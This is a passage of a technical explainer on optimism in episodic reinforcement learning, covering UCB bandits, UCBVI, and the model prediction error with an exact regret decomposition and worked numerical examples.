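# Optimism in reinforcement learning: proving that an estimated Q-function never underestimates the true value, and the role of the model prediction error

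## The learning problem and the idea of optimism

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions in an environment whose rules it does not know at the start, collects rewards, and uses what it has seen to choose better actions later. It gets data only from the actions it takes, so if it settles too early on a mediocre course, it may never discover a better one. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is an old remedy for this. The learner scores each action by the highest value that is still plausible given the data, instead of by its average so far, and takes the action with the highest score. Either the action is as good as its score, or taking it gives the learner data to correct an estimate that was too high.

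### States, values and the Bellman equations

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, in which the learner goes through K episodes of H steps each. At step h the learner is in a state s (one of S), takes an action a (one of A), receives a reward whose mean rₕ(s,a) lies between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that, at a given step, these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities. They add that dropping this assumption requires little beyond some extra technical work.

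A policy π gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, for every step and state. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s and following π. Its Q-function Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the learner takes action a at step h and then follows π from step h+1 on.

One more piece of notation saves a great deal of writing. For any function V of the state, PₕV is the expected value of V at the next state:

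(PₕV)(s,a) = Σ over s′ of Pₕ(s′|s,a) · V(s′).

The Bellman equations then tie the value at one step to the value at the next. For a fixed policy that picks action πₕ(s) in state s, they are

Qₕ^π = rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁^π and Vₕ^π(s) = Qₕ^π(s, πₕ(s)),

and for the best policy

Qₕ* = rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁* and Vₕ*(s) = maxₐ Qₕ*(s,a).

All values after the last step, H, are zero, so anyone who knows r and P can compute the optimal values backwards from step H to step 1. This procedure, called value iteration, yields a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every state at every step.

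In a two-step example, going left from the starting state gives a reward of 0.3 and leads to state x, while going right gives no reward and leads to x or y with probability ½ each. At the last step, the best action has value 0.2 in x and 1.0 in y. Then Q₁* is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for left and 0 + ½·0.2 + ½·1.0 = 0.6 for right, so the best policy goes right, even though going left gives a larger immediate reward.

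### Regret and sample complexity

There are two usual ways to score a learner that does not know P. Regret is the total reward it loses, over all K episodes, compared with playing the best policy throughout. If πᵏ is the policy it uses in episode k and s₁ᵏ the state in which that episode starts,

Regret(K) = Σ over k of [ V₁*(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^(πᵏ)(s₁ᵏ) ].

Every term in the regret is at least zero. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode stays constant, but if it grows like √K, the average loss shrinks like 1/√K.

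Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can identify, with probability at least 1−δ, an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best. It ignores the reward lost during training, which regret measures. The lecture notes *Exploration* give the example of a learner that runs a fixed policy throughout training and works out a good one at the end. Such a learner can have excellent sample complexity but very high regret.

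Most of the theory concentrates on regret because a low-regret algorithm can easily be turned into one with low sample complexity. Suppose that starting states come from the same distribution in every episode, and that the learner picks one of its K policies uniformly at random at the end. The expected shortfall of that policy equals the expected regret divided by K. If the expected regret is at most C√K, then C²/ε² episodes are therefore enough for an expected shortfall of at most ε; with C = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes. To get a high-probability guarantee, Jamieson, in *Online Reinforcement Learning*, uses Markov's inequality (the shortfall exceeds twice its expected bound with probability at most ½), then repeats the whole run a few times and keeps the policy that tests best.

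### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A learner that estimates everything by averages and acts greedily on the estimates can fail even when there is only one state and one step. This problem is called a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines. In each of K rounds, the learner pulls one of A arms and sees only that arm's reward.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two arms. One always pays ½. The other is a biased coin that pays 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so it pays ¼ more per round on average. The learner tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. With probability ¼, the coin's first toss pays 0. The learner then pulls the sure arm in every later round, because that arm's average stays at ½ and the coin's stays at 0 without further tosses. Over 10,000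 rounds, it earns about 2,500 less than it would have by always tossing the coin.

Later tosses can also make the learner drop the coin. If ties go to the coin, this happens as soon as tails outnumber heads, and by the gambler's-ruin formula the chance that they ever do is ⅓. On average across all runs, the greedy learner therefore loses roughly 830 over 10,000 rounds, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

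Greedy choice fails here because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Foster and Rakhlin point out that it would work well if each round revealed the rewards of both arms, since the coin's sample average would then recover without the learner having to pull it.

One can also make the learner explore by having it pull a random arm in a small fraction of rounds. This works for bandits but is wasteful, because the learner keeps testing arms after the data are sufficient to rule them out. With the best choice of that fraction, the regret guarantee is of order A^(1/3)·K^(2/3), compared with √(AK) for the optimistic rule below. For two arms and a million rounds, these are about 12,600 and 1,400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

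### The optimistic rule and its proof

Let r(a) be the true mean of arm a, r̄(a) its average so far and n(a) the number of pulls. The optimistic rule, known as UCB for "upper confidence bound", adds to each average a bonus

Γ(a) = √( log(2AK/δ) / (2n(a)) )

and pulls the arm with the highest upper bound U(a) = r̄(a) + Γ(a). The size of Γ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent rewards in [0,1] can stray from its mean. With this bonus, the average of a given arm after a given number of pulls misses by more than Γ with probability at most δ/(AK). There are A arms and at most K possible numbers of pulls, so with probability at least 1−δ no average ever misses by more than its bonus. That is the good event, and the rest of the argument contains no probability at all.

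Write a* for the best arm and a for the arm the learner pulls. The loss in that round splits into three brackets, as in *Exploration*:

r(a*) − r(a) = [ r(a*) − U(a*) ] + [ U(a*) − U(a) ] + [ U(a) − r(a) ].

On the good event, the estimate is optimistic, meaning U(a*) is at least r(a*), so r(a*) − U(a*) is at most zero. The learner chose a because it had the highest upper bound, so U(a*) − U(a) is also at most zero. The remaining term is U(a) − r(a). Since r(a) is at least r̄(a) − Γ(a), this term is at most 2Γ(a), the full width of the confidence interval around the arm just pulled.

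So the learner never loses more in a round than the width of the chosen arm's interval, and pulling that arm shrinks the interval. The proof uses the upper bound only at the best arm and the lower bound only at the chosen one. Since the learner does not know which arm is best, the simplest safe choice is to make every upper bound valid.

In the coin example, let K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, so the bonus after n pulls of an arm is 2.61/√n. After an unlucky first toss, the upper bounds are 3.11 for the sure arm and 2.61 for the coin. Both exceed the largest possible reward, but this does no harm. The learner pulls the sure arm, whose bound falls to 2.34, so it tries the coin next. Each pull of the sure arm loses ¼. On the good event, the learner can pull the sure arm again after n pulls only if ¼ ≤ 2·2.61/√n, which fails once n reaches 435. With probability at least 95 per cent, the learner therefore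 pulls the sure arm at most 435 times in 10,000 rounds and loses at most 109, compared with about 2,500 for the stuck greedy learner.

In Jamieson's version, adding up the widths gives a regret of at most 2√(2AK·log(2AK/δ)) for any set of A arms. This is close to the best possible worst-case bound, because Foster and Rakhlin show that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AK) on some bandit problem.

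### What changes over several steps

Random exploration is wasteful even in one-step problems, and with more steps the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially. The usual example is the combination lock, a chain of H states with A actions in each. One action moves the learner to the next state, and any other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is a 1 for the right action in the last state. A learner that picks actions at random opens the lock with probability 1/A^H, which for two actions and 20 steps is about once in a million episodes. Until it succeeds, every average reward is zero, so a greedy learner has no basis for preferring one action to another. A learner that knows the lock is deterministic and treats every untried action as promising does much better. With two actions, there is one wrong action in each of the 20 states, and each failed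 episode rules one out, so the learner fails at most 20 times.

The harder problem is that the learner cannot directly sample Qₕ*, the value it is trying to estimate. In a bandit, each reward is a noisy sample of r(a). But Qₕ*, as Jamieson stresses, includes the reward from playing optimally at all later steps, which the learner does not yet know how to do. It has to use its own estimate of Vₕ₊₁* instead, so errors at step h+1 carry over to the estimate at step h.

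In the two-step episode above, suppose that bad luck in state y has left the learner with a last-step estimate of 0.7 when the true value is 1.0, and that every other estimate is exact. The learner then values going right at ½·0.2 + ½·0.7 = 0.45, below the 0.5 for going left. It always goes left, which never leads to y, so it never corrects the estimate of 0.7. More experience at the starting state would not help, because the learner already knows the rewards and transition probabilities there exactly. To guarantee that its estimates at step 1 are upper bounds, its estimates at step 2 must be upper bounds too.

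Chen and colleagues trace the principle of optimism to Lai and Robbins, who introduced it for bandits in 1985. Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation method brought it into reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. In this method, the learner chooses the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, handles many states by planning as if any action the learner has not yet tried often enough in a given state gave the maximum reward. In 2010, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's UCRL2 replaced this all-or-nothing threshold with confidence regions around the transition probabilities, and the learner plans in the most favourable process that fits them. In 2017, Azar, Osband and Munos moved the optimism from the transition probabilities to the values. Their algorithm, UCBVI, runs ordinary value iteration on estimated transitions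 and adds a bonus at each step. Chen and colleagues call it the first to achieve asymptotically near-optimal regret; later model-based algorithms reach the optimal rate even when data are scarce.

The backward recursion at the heart of UCBVI, before any clipping, is

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + (P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a) + Γₕ(s,a) and V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a),

where P̂ₕ holds the observed transition frequencies. The learner then follows the greedy policy for Q̂. If the estimates are optimistic, Foster and Rakhlin show, an analogue of the bandit bound holds. The loss in an episode is at most the sum, over the H steps, of the expected gap between Q̂ₕ and rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁, with the expectation over the states and actions that the learner's own policy visits. This gap is the model prediction error ι with its sign reversed, and it takes over the part that the width of the confidence interval played for a single arm.

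## The model prediction error and an exact formula for regret

For optimistic estimates, the learner's loss is at most the expected gap between Q̂ₕ and rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ along its own path. The same gap appears in an exact formula for the loss that holds for any estimates, optimistic or not. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove this formula in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* and call rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − Q̂ₕ the model prediction error.

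### Definition and sign

The model prediction error at step h is

ιₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + (PₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a) − Q̂ₕ(s,a).

The sum rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is the value of action a under the true reward and transition probabilities, taking the learner's estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ of later value as given. Q̂ₕ(s,a) is the value the learner assigns to the action. The error ι is negative if Q̂ₕ(s,a) is higher than the sum and positive if it is lower. An optimistic algorithm is therefore designed to make ι negative.

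ι compares Q̂ with the value implied by the learner's own next-step estimate, not with the true value, so it can be zero where Q̂ is badly wrong. In the earlier two-step example, the learner estimated state y at 0.7 instead of 1.0 and so valued going right at 0.45 instead of 0.6. At the starting state ι is zero, because the true transition probabilities give 0.45 when y has value 0.7. The error of 0.3 appears at y, where the true reward is 1.0 and the estimate is 0.7. Each mistake is counted in ι at the state and action where it arises, whereas the difference Q* − Q̂ at the start includes mistakes from all later steps.

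The word "model" in the name makes sense for algorithms like UCBVI. If Q̂ₕ = rₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ, without clipping, then subtracting gives

ιₕ = (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ − Γₕ.

Apart from the bonus, the model prediction error is the error in the next value predicted from the estimated transition probabilities. Cai and colleagues point out that mistakes about the transitions affect the regret only through this error, so confusing two next states with the same estimated value does not add to the regret.

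Other sources of error also contribute to ι. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhong and Zhang, 2023) studies an algorithm that updates its estimates once per batch of episodes, using the average reward of the previous batch, while an adversary may change the rewards from episode to episode. Its ι is the sum of the transition error described above and the difference between the current reward and that average. Clipping also changes ι, because it changes Q̂. The learner cannot compute ι, which depends on the unknown Pₕ, so ι appears only in the proof.

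### Other names, and which of them flip the sign

The literature has no settled name or sign for this quantity. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs*, use the same name and sign as Cai and colleagues. Zhong and Zhang use the same sign but call the quantity the Bellman error and write it as δ. They use ι for a logarithmic factor, as is common in this field.

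"Bellman error" often means −ι, or Q̂ₕ − rₕ − PₕV̂ₕ₊₁. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) and *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) both use the term this way. The "surplus" also has the opposite sign to ι, so it is positive when an estimate is too high. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019) introduced that name for optimistic algorithms, and notes that similar terms occur in many earlier regret proofs.

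Work on learning from fixed datasets uses "model evaluation error" for the quantity with the same sign as ι. The temporal-difference error, r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Q̂ₕ(s,a), also has this sign, but it refers to a single observed transition with reward r and next state s′. Its average over all possible rewards and next states is ι, and some authors call that average the temporal-difference error too.

### The formula and its proof

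Let π̂ be the policy that the learner plays in an episode. The formula requires V̂ₕ to be the average of Q̂ₕ under that policy:

V̂ₕ(s) = Σₐ π̂ₕ(a|s) · Q̂ₕ(s,a).

The usual shorthand for such an average is ⟨Q̂ₕ, π̂ₕ⟩. For a greedy policy it is simply the largest Q̂-value in the state. Write E_π for the expectation over the states and actions that policy π visits, starting from s₁. Then

V₁*(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) = Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩ + Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ] − Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ].

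The left side, the learner's expected loss in the episode, equals a policy term plus a best-path error minus an own-path error. The policy term, Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩, compares the actions of the best policy with those of the learner, using the learner's own estimates. The best-path error, Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ], adds up ι along the path of the best policy, and the own-path error, Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ], adds it up along the learner's path.

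The proof inserts the learner's estimate V̂₁ between the two true values:

V₁* − V₁^π̂ = [ V₁* − V̂₁ ] + [ V̂₁ − V₁^π̂ ].

V₁* − V̂₁ is how far the learner's estimate falls below the best possible value, and V̂₁ − V₁^π̂ is how much the learner overestimates the value of its own policy. We can expand each difference step by step.

**From V̂ to the best policy.** At step h, in any state, both values are averages of a Q-function under a policy:

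Vₕ* − V̂ₕ = ⟨Qₕ*, πₕ*⟩ − ⟨Q̂ₕ, π̂ₕ⟩.

Adding and subtracting ⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ*⟩ separates the error in the Q-values from the difference between the policies:

Vₕ* − V̂ₕ = ⟨Qₕ* − Q̂ₕ, πₕ*⟩ + ⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩.

The Bellman equation gives Qₕ* = rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁*, and the definition of ι, rearranged, gives Q̂ₕ = rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − ιₕ. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward:

Qₕ* − Q̂ₕ = Pₕ(Vₕ₊₁* − V̂ₕ₊₁) + ιₕ.

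Putting this into the previous line yields a recursion:

Vₕ* − V̂ₕ = ⟨Pₕ(Vₕ₊₁* − V̂ₕ₊₁), πₕ*⟩ + ⟨ιₕ, πₕ*⟩ + ⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩.

The expression ⟨Pₕ(Vₕ₊₁* − V̂ₕ₊₁), πₕ*⟩ is the expected gap at the next state when the best policy picks the action. So the gap at step h is the expected gap at step h+1 plus two contributions from step h itself. Applying the recursion to step h+1, then to step h+2 and so on, pushes the remaining gap to the end of the episode, where all values are zero. Only the contributions are left:

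V₁*(s₁) − V̂₁(s₁) = Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩.

Both expectations follow the best policy, because it picked the action each time the recursion moved one step forward.

**From the learner's policy to V̂.** Here both values are averages under the same policy π̂, so no policy difference appears:

V̂ₕ − Vₕ^π̂ = ⟨Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂, π̂ₕ⟩.

The Bellman equation for π̂ and the definition of ι give

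Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂ = Pₕ(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁^π̂) − ιₕ,

and the same repeated substitution, now along the path of π̂, leads to

V̂₁(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) = −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ].

Adding the two results proves the formula, and summing it over K episodes gives Regret(K). The expansion along the learner's own path is also widely used on its own. For instance, *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) writes the amount by which the learner overestimates its policy's value as the sum of the expected surpluses.

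Zhong and Zhang obtain both halves from a single lemma. For any Q̂, any policy π̂ that defines V̂, and any other policy π′,

V̂₁ − V₁^π′ = Σₕ E_π′⟨Q̂ₕ, π̂ₕ − πₕ′⟩ − Σₕ E_π′[ιₕ].

Setting π′ = π* gives the first half with its signs reversed, and setting π′ = π̂ gives the second. The lemma also shows that any fixed policy, optimal or not, can take the place of π*, since the proof needs only that policy's Bellman equation.

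### An equality for any estimates

The derivation contains no inequality, no probability bound and no assumption about where Q̂ came from. Q̂ could be a table of averages, the output of a neural network or a list of random numbers. Cai and colleagues prove their regret bound for a setting with linear structure, but they stress that the decomposition does not need it.

Two extreme choices of Q̂ make this concrete. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, then V̂ is zero and ι is just the reward. The policy term vanishes, and the formula reads: the loss is the expected reward of the best policy minus the expected reward of the learner's policy. That is true but useless. If Q̂ is instead the exact Q-function of the learner's own policy, ι is zero everywhere and the whole loss sits in the policy term:

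V₁* − V₁^π̂ = Σₕ E_π*⟨Qₕ^π̂, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩.

This special case is the performance difference lemma, a standard tool for analysing algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. The choice of Q̂ changes how the loss is divided among the terms, but not the total. A regret bound requires a Q̂ for which every term has a known upper bound.

The formula requires only that V̂ match the policy the learner plays. It does not apply, for example, if the learner computes V̂ as the maximum of Q̂ but takes a random action in a tenth of its steps. One then has to either recompute V̂ for the policy with the random actions, which also changes ι, or add a term for the mismatch.

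### What the terms measure

If the learner is greedy, the policy term is at most zero, because the greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q̂-value in every state. No other policy, including the optimal one, can have a higher average Q̂ there. An algorithm that moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy after each episode, such as the OPPO algorithm of Cai and colleagues, can have a positive policy term, so its analysis must bound that term separately.

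The two error terms have opposite signs and weight the same function ι differently, one by the best policy's paths and the other by the learner's. An underestimate (positive ι) at a state and action raises the loss if the best policy would visit them, and an overestimate (negative ι) raises the loss if the learner visits them. The error cancels where both policies visit a state and action equally often.

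For a learner that gathers its own data, the best-path error is much harder to control than the own-path error. By following its own path, the learner collects new data on the states and actions that make up the own-path error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation*, write that after an episode the learner either loses less next time, because the uncertainty on its path has shrunk, or moves on to states and actions it has not explored. The learner may get no data on the best policy's path, because it does not know that policy and may never follow it.

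An underestimate on the best path can also keep a greedy learner away permanently, as it did with the coin and state y, whereas an overestimate draws the learner to where it can find the mistake. Positive errors off the visited path are therefore more dangerous than equally large negative errors on it.

Cai and colleagues recount that earlier guarantees for policy optimisation assumed the state space was already well explored. Often this meant assuming a simulator that the learner could start from any state, or a limit on how far the data could differ from the states that other policies visit. Such assumptions supply data on the best policy's path, but they often fail in practice. Optimism does not need data on that path. If ι is at most zero everywhere, the best-path error is also at most zero, and a greedy learner's loss is at most the overestimation on its own path.

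### A worked example

Suppose a start state has two actions, L and R, neither of which gives an immediate reward. L leads to state A, which is worth 0.5. R leads with equal probability to B, worth 1, or C, worth 0.2. R is therefore worth 0.6, and the best policy chooses it. We first assume the learner knows the values of A, B and C exactly, so ι can be nonzero only at the start state.

Suppose the learner has tried R four times and reached B exactly once, an outcome with probability ¼. Without a bonus, it values R at ¼·1 + ¾·0.2 = 0.4 and L, correctly, at 0.5, so it takes L and loses 0.1 compared with taking R. The policy term is Q̂(R) − Q̂(L) = −0.1, the best-path error is ι(R) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the own-path error is ι(L) = 0. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives −0.1 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.1, which is the true loss.

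A second learner has the same data about R but adds bonuses of 0.25 for R and 0.3 for L, which it has tried less often. Its estimates are 0.65 for R and 0.8 for L, so it also takes L and loses 0.1. This time the policy term is −0.15. The best-path error is 0.6 − 0.65 = −0.05, and the own-path error, which the formula subtracts, is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The sum is −0.15 − 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.1.

The two learners behave identically in this episode but differently later. The learner without bonuses keeps going to A, and each visit confirms its estimate of 0.5. Its error of 0.2 concerns R, which it no longer takes, so the error is never corrected. Over 10,000 episodes it loses 1,000. For the learner with bonuses, the error that contributes 0.3 to its regret concerns L, the action it is taking, so the bonus for L shrinks with every visit. If bonuses fall like 1/√n and it had taken L three times before,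 the bonus for L drops to 0.15 after about a dozen tries in total. Its estimate for L is then 0.65, level with R. After one more try, the estimate for L falls below that for R, so the learner takes R and starts to correct its unlucky estimate of R.

The positive error can also occur after the start. Suppose the learner uses no bonus and its only mistake is to estimate B, which offers a single action, at 0.7, like state y in the earlier example. The learner again estimates R at 0.45 and takes L. The error ι is 0.3 in B and zero elsewhere, and the best policy reaches B half the time, so the best-path error is 0.15. The table compares the three cases.

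| Estimates | Q̂(L) | Q̂(R) | Policy term | Best-path error | Own-path error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, unlucky data on R | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Same data, with bonuses | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| No bonus, B estimated at 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |

### From expected paths to the observed path

The own-path error is an average over all the paths π̂ might take. A regret proof usually needs ι on the path the learner actually took, because those are the states and actions whose counts increase. Replacing the average with the observed path adds a term for the random difference between the two.

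Write (sₕ, aₕ) for the state and action that the learner actually meets at step h, and Gₕ = V̂ₕ − Vₕ^π̂ for the amount by which it overrates its policy from step h on. Cai and colleagues show that

Gₕ(sₕ) = Gₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − ιₕ(sₕ,aₕ) + Dₕ,₁ + Dₕ,₂.

The two corrections are

Dₕ,₁ = ⟨Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂, π̂ₕ⟩(sₕ) − (Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂)(sₕ,aₕ),

Dₕ,₂ = (PₕGₕ₊₁)(sₕ,aₕ) − Gₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁).

Dₕ,₁ is an average over the actions that the policy could have drawn, minus the value at the action it drew. Dₕ,₂ is the same difference for the next state. Substituting Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂ = PₕGₕ₊₁ − ιₕ into Dₕ,₁ verifies the equation, because everything cancels except Gₕ(sₕ). Dₕ,₁ is zero for a greedy policy that picks one definite action.

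To illustrate the second correction, suppose a learner that estimates B at 0.7 plays R anyway. It values its policy at 0.45 when the true value is 0.6, so G₁ = −0.15. At the next step, G₂ is −0.3 in B and 0 in C, which average to −0.15. If the learner lands in B, the observed path contains the error ι = 0.3 and the correction is −0.15 + 0.3 = 0.15, so the sum is −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15. If it lands in C, the path contains no error and the correction is −0.15. In both cases the sum equals G₁, and the correction is 0.15 or −0.15 with equal chance.

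Each correction has mean zero given everything that happened before the draw. A running total of such terms is a martingale, the mathematical model of a player's winnings in a fair game. Call the total over all steps and episodes M, and mark the quantities of episode k with a k. The regret is then

Regret(K) = Σₖ Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕᵏ, πₕ* − πₕᵏ⟩ + M + Σₖ Σₕ ( E_π*[ιₕᵏ] − ιₕᵏ(sₕᵏ,aₕᵏ) ).

This too is an equality. Only the next step, limiting the size of M, needs a probability bound. When all estimates lie between 0 and H, each correction is at most 2H in size, and there are 2HK of them. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales, then gives

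|M| ≤ 4H · √( HK · log(4/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For H = 10, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 265,000. That is roughly 0.26 per episode, where the largest possible reward in an episode is 10. After only 10,000 episodes it would be 2.6 per episode. M grows like √K, so it does not spoil a regret bound of that order, and it does not depend on the number of states or actions. Zhong and Zhang keep the expectation in their formula and switch to the observed path later in the proof, at a cost of the same order.

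### Related decompositions

Osband and colleagues also split the loss of a greedy learner at V̂₁, but they expand only the part that follows the learner's own path. They leave the other part, V₁* − V̂₁, as it is and call it "pessimism". In the L and R example, pessimism is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the learner without bonuses and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the one with them. Their version is also an equality, and it shows that a regret bound needs optimism only at the starting state. Wang and colleagues assume that Q̂ is at least Q* everywhere and exceeds rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ by no more than a known margin. The loss is then at most the sum of the margins on the observed path plus a mean-zero term. This result is an inequality and does not apply to estimates that fail the assumption.

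Proofs that apply optimism first are still common. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) first replaces V₁* with the larger V̂₁ on the good event, then expands V̂₁ along the observed path into reward noise, transition noise and the overestimation at each step. This makes the proof shorter and, when optimism holds, loosens the bound only slightly, because the dropped terms are at most zero for a greedy learner.

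Expanding V₁* − V̂₁ as well is useful when optimism holds only approximately. Zhong and colleagues study an environment whose rewards and transition probabilities drift over time, so even recent data come from a slightly different problem than the current one. They cannot guarantee that ι is at most zero, but they show that, with high probability, it is at most the drift in the reward parameters over the recent episodes used for fitting, plus H√d times the drift in the transition parameters, where d is the number of features in their linear model. Through the best-path error, this adds regret in proportion to how much the environment has changed.

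## How a non-positive error makes the Q-function an upper bound

When ι ≤ 0, the best-path error cannot add to the loss. Most authors define optimism by a different condition, Q̂ ≥ Q*. For a greedy learner, ι ≤ 0 everywhere implies Q̂ ≥ Q*, but Q̂ ≥ Q* does not imply ι ≤ 0. For other learners, neither implication is guaranteed.

### The induction for a greedy learner

Suppose that V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a) and that ιₕ(s,a) ≤ 0 for every step, state and action. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, V̂ and V* are both zero, so V̂ is at least V* there. Now assume that V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁* in every state. Rearranging the definition of ι gives

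Q̂ₕ = rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − ιₕ ≥ rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁* = Qₕ*.

Dropping −ιₕ can only lower the sum, because −ιₕ is at least zero. Replacing V̂ₕ₊₁ with Vₕ₊₁* can only lower it too, because Pₕ averages with non-negative weights. If a* is the best action in state s, then

V̂ₕ(s) ≥ Q̂ₕ(s,a*) ≥ Qₕ*(s,a*) = Vₕ*(s),

which is the assumption needed for the next step back.

In the earlier example, L leads to A, worth 0.5, and R leads with equal probability to B, worth 1, or C, worth 0.2. Suppose the learner estimates A at 0.6, B at 1 and C at 0.4, and adds 0.05 to the estimate for each action at the start. Then Q̂(L) is 0.65 and Q̂(R) is 0.75, each 0.15 above the true value. For R, the excess is the 0.05 added at the start plus half of the 0.2 by which the learner overestimates C. Because ι is never positive, these excesses add up along the path without any negative terms to offset them.

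### When V̂ averages over the current policy

The inequality V̂ₕ(s) ≥ Q̂ₕ(s,a*) requires V̂ₕ(s) to be the maximum of Q̂ₕ(s,·) over actions. In OPPO, the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, V̂ₕ is instead the average ⟨Q̂ₕ, π̂ₕ⟩. This average can be lower than Q̂ₕ(s,a*), and the induction then fails.

A similar induction still works if the learner's own policy takes the place of the best one. The earlier identity

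Q̂ₕ − Qₕ^π̂ = Pₕ(V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁^π̂) − ιₕ

shows that if V̂ is at least V^π̂ at step h+1, then Q̂ is at least Q^π̂ at step h. Averaging both under π̂ gives the same inequality for the values. So ι ≤ 0 guarantees only that the learner does not underrate the policy it is playing.

Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads to a last-step state with two actions, worth 1 and 0. The policy picks each with probability ½, as OPPO's does in its first episode. If the learner knows all the rewards and transition probabilities, it estimates the value of both that state and the action leading to it as 0.5. The error ι is zero everywhere, but the estimate for the first action is below its optimal value, Q* = 1.

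The distinction is easy to miss because Cai and colleagues describe the condition ι ≤ 0 itself as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Their regret proof is sound all the same, since it relies on the exact formula and not on Q̂ ≥ Q*. When ι ≤ 0, the first half of that formula gives

V₁*(s₁) − V̂₁(s₁) ≤ Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩.

The starting estimate can therefore fall below the optimal value by at most the policy term, which the analysis of OPPO bounds separately. In the example, the shortfall and the policy term both equal 0.5. A proof that begins by replacing V₁* with V̂₁ as an upper bound would be wrong for such an algorithm.

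### An upper bound with a positive error

For the converse, return to the process in which R is worth 0.6. Let the learner estimate both B and C at 1, R at 0.7, and everything else correctly. Every estimate is at least the true optimal value. But R leads to states that the learner values at 1, so

ι(R) = 1 − 0.7 = +0.3.

The learner might hold such estimates if it knew from some other source that R is worth at most 0.7.

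The estimate still exceeds the true value despite this positive error. Along the best policy's path, the error is 0.3 at the start, zero at B and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 at C, which the policy reaches half the time. The best-path error is therefore 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which equals the true value of 0.6 minus the estimate of 0.7. The estimate can therefore be an upper bound on Q* even if ι is positive in one place, as long as overestimates further along the path outweigh it. An upper bound guarantees that the sum of the best-path error and the policy term is at most zero.

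### Bounding the error for V̂

There are two standard ways to prove optimism for an algorithm that sets Q̂ₕ = rₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ. One shows that the bonus Γₕ is at least (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁, the error in predicting the learner's own next-step value estimate. Since ιₕ = (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ − Γₕ, this makes ιₕ non-positive, and optimism follows by induction. The other shows that the bonus is at least (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V*ₕ₊₁, which has the true optimal value in place of the estimate.

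After n visits to a state and action, P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the n observed next states. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of such an average when the function is chosen before the data arrive. It doesn't apply directly to V̂ₕ₊₁, because the learner computes V̂ₕ₊₁ from the same episodes, including what happened after those transitions.

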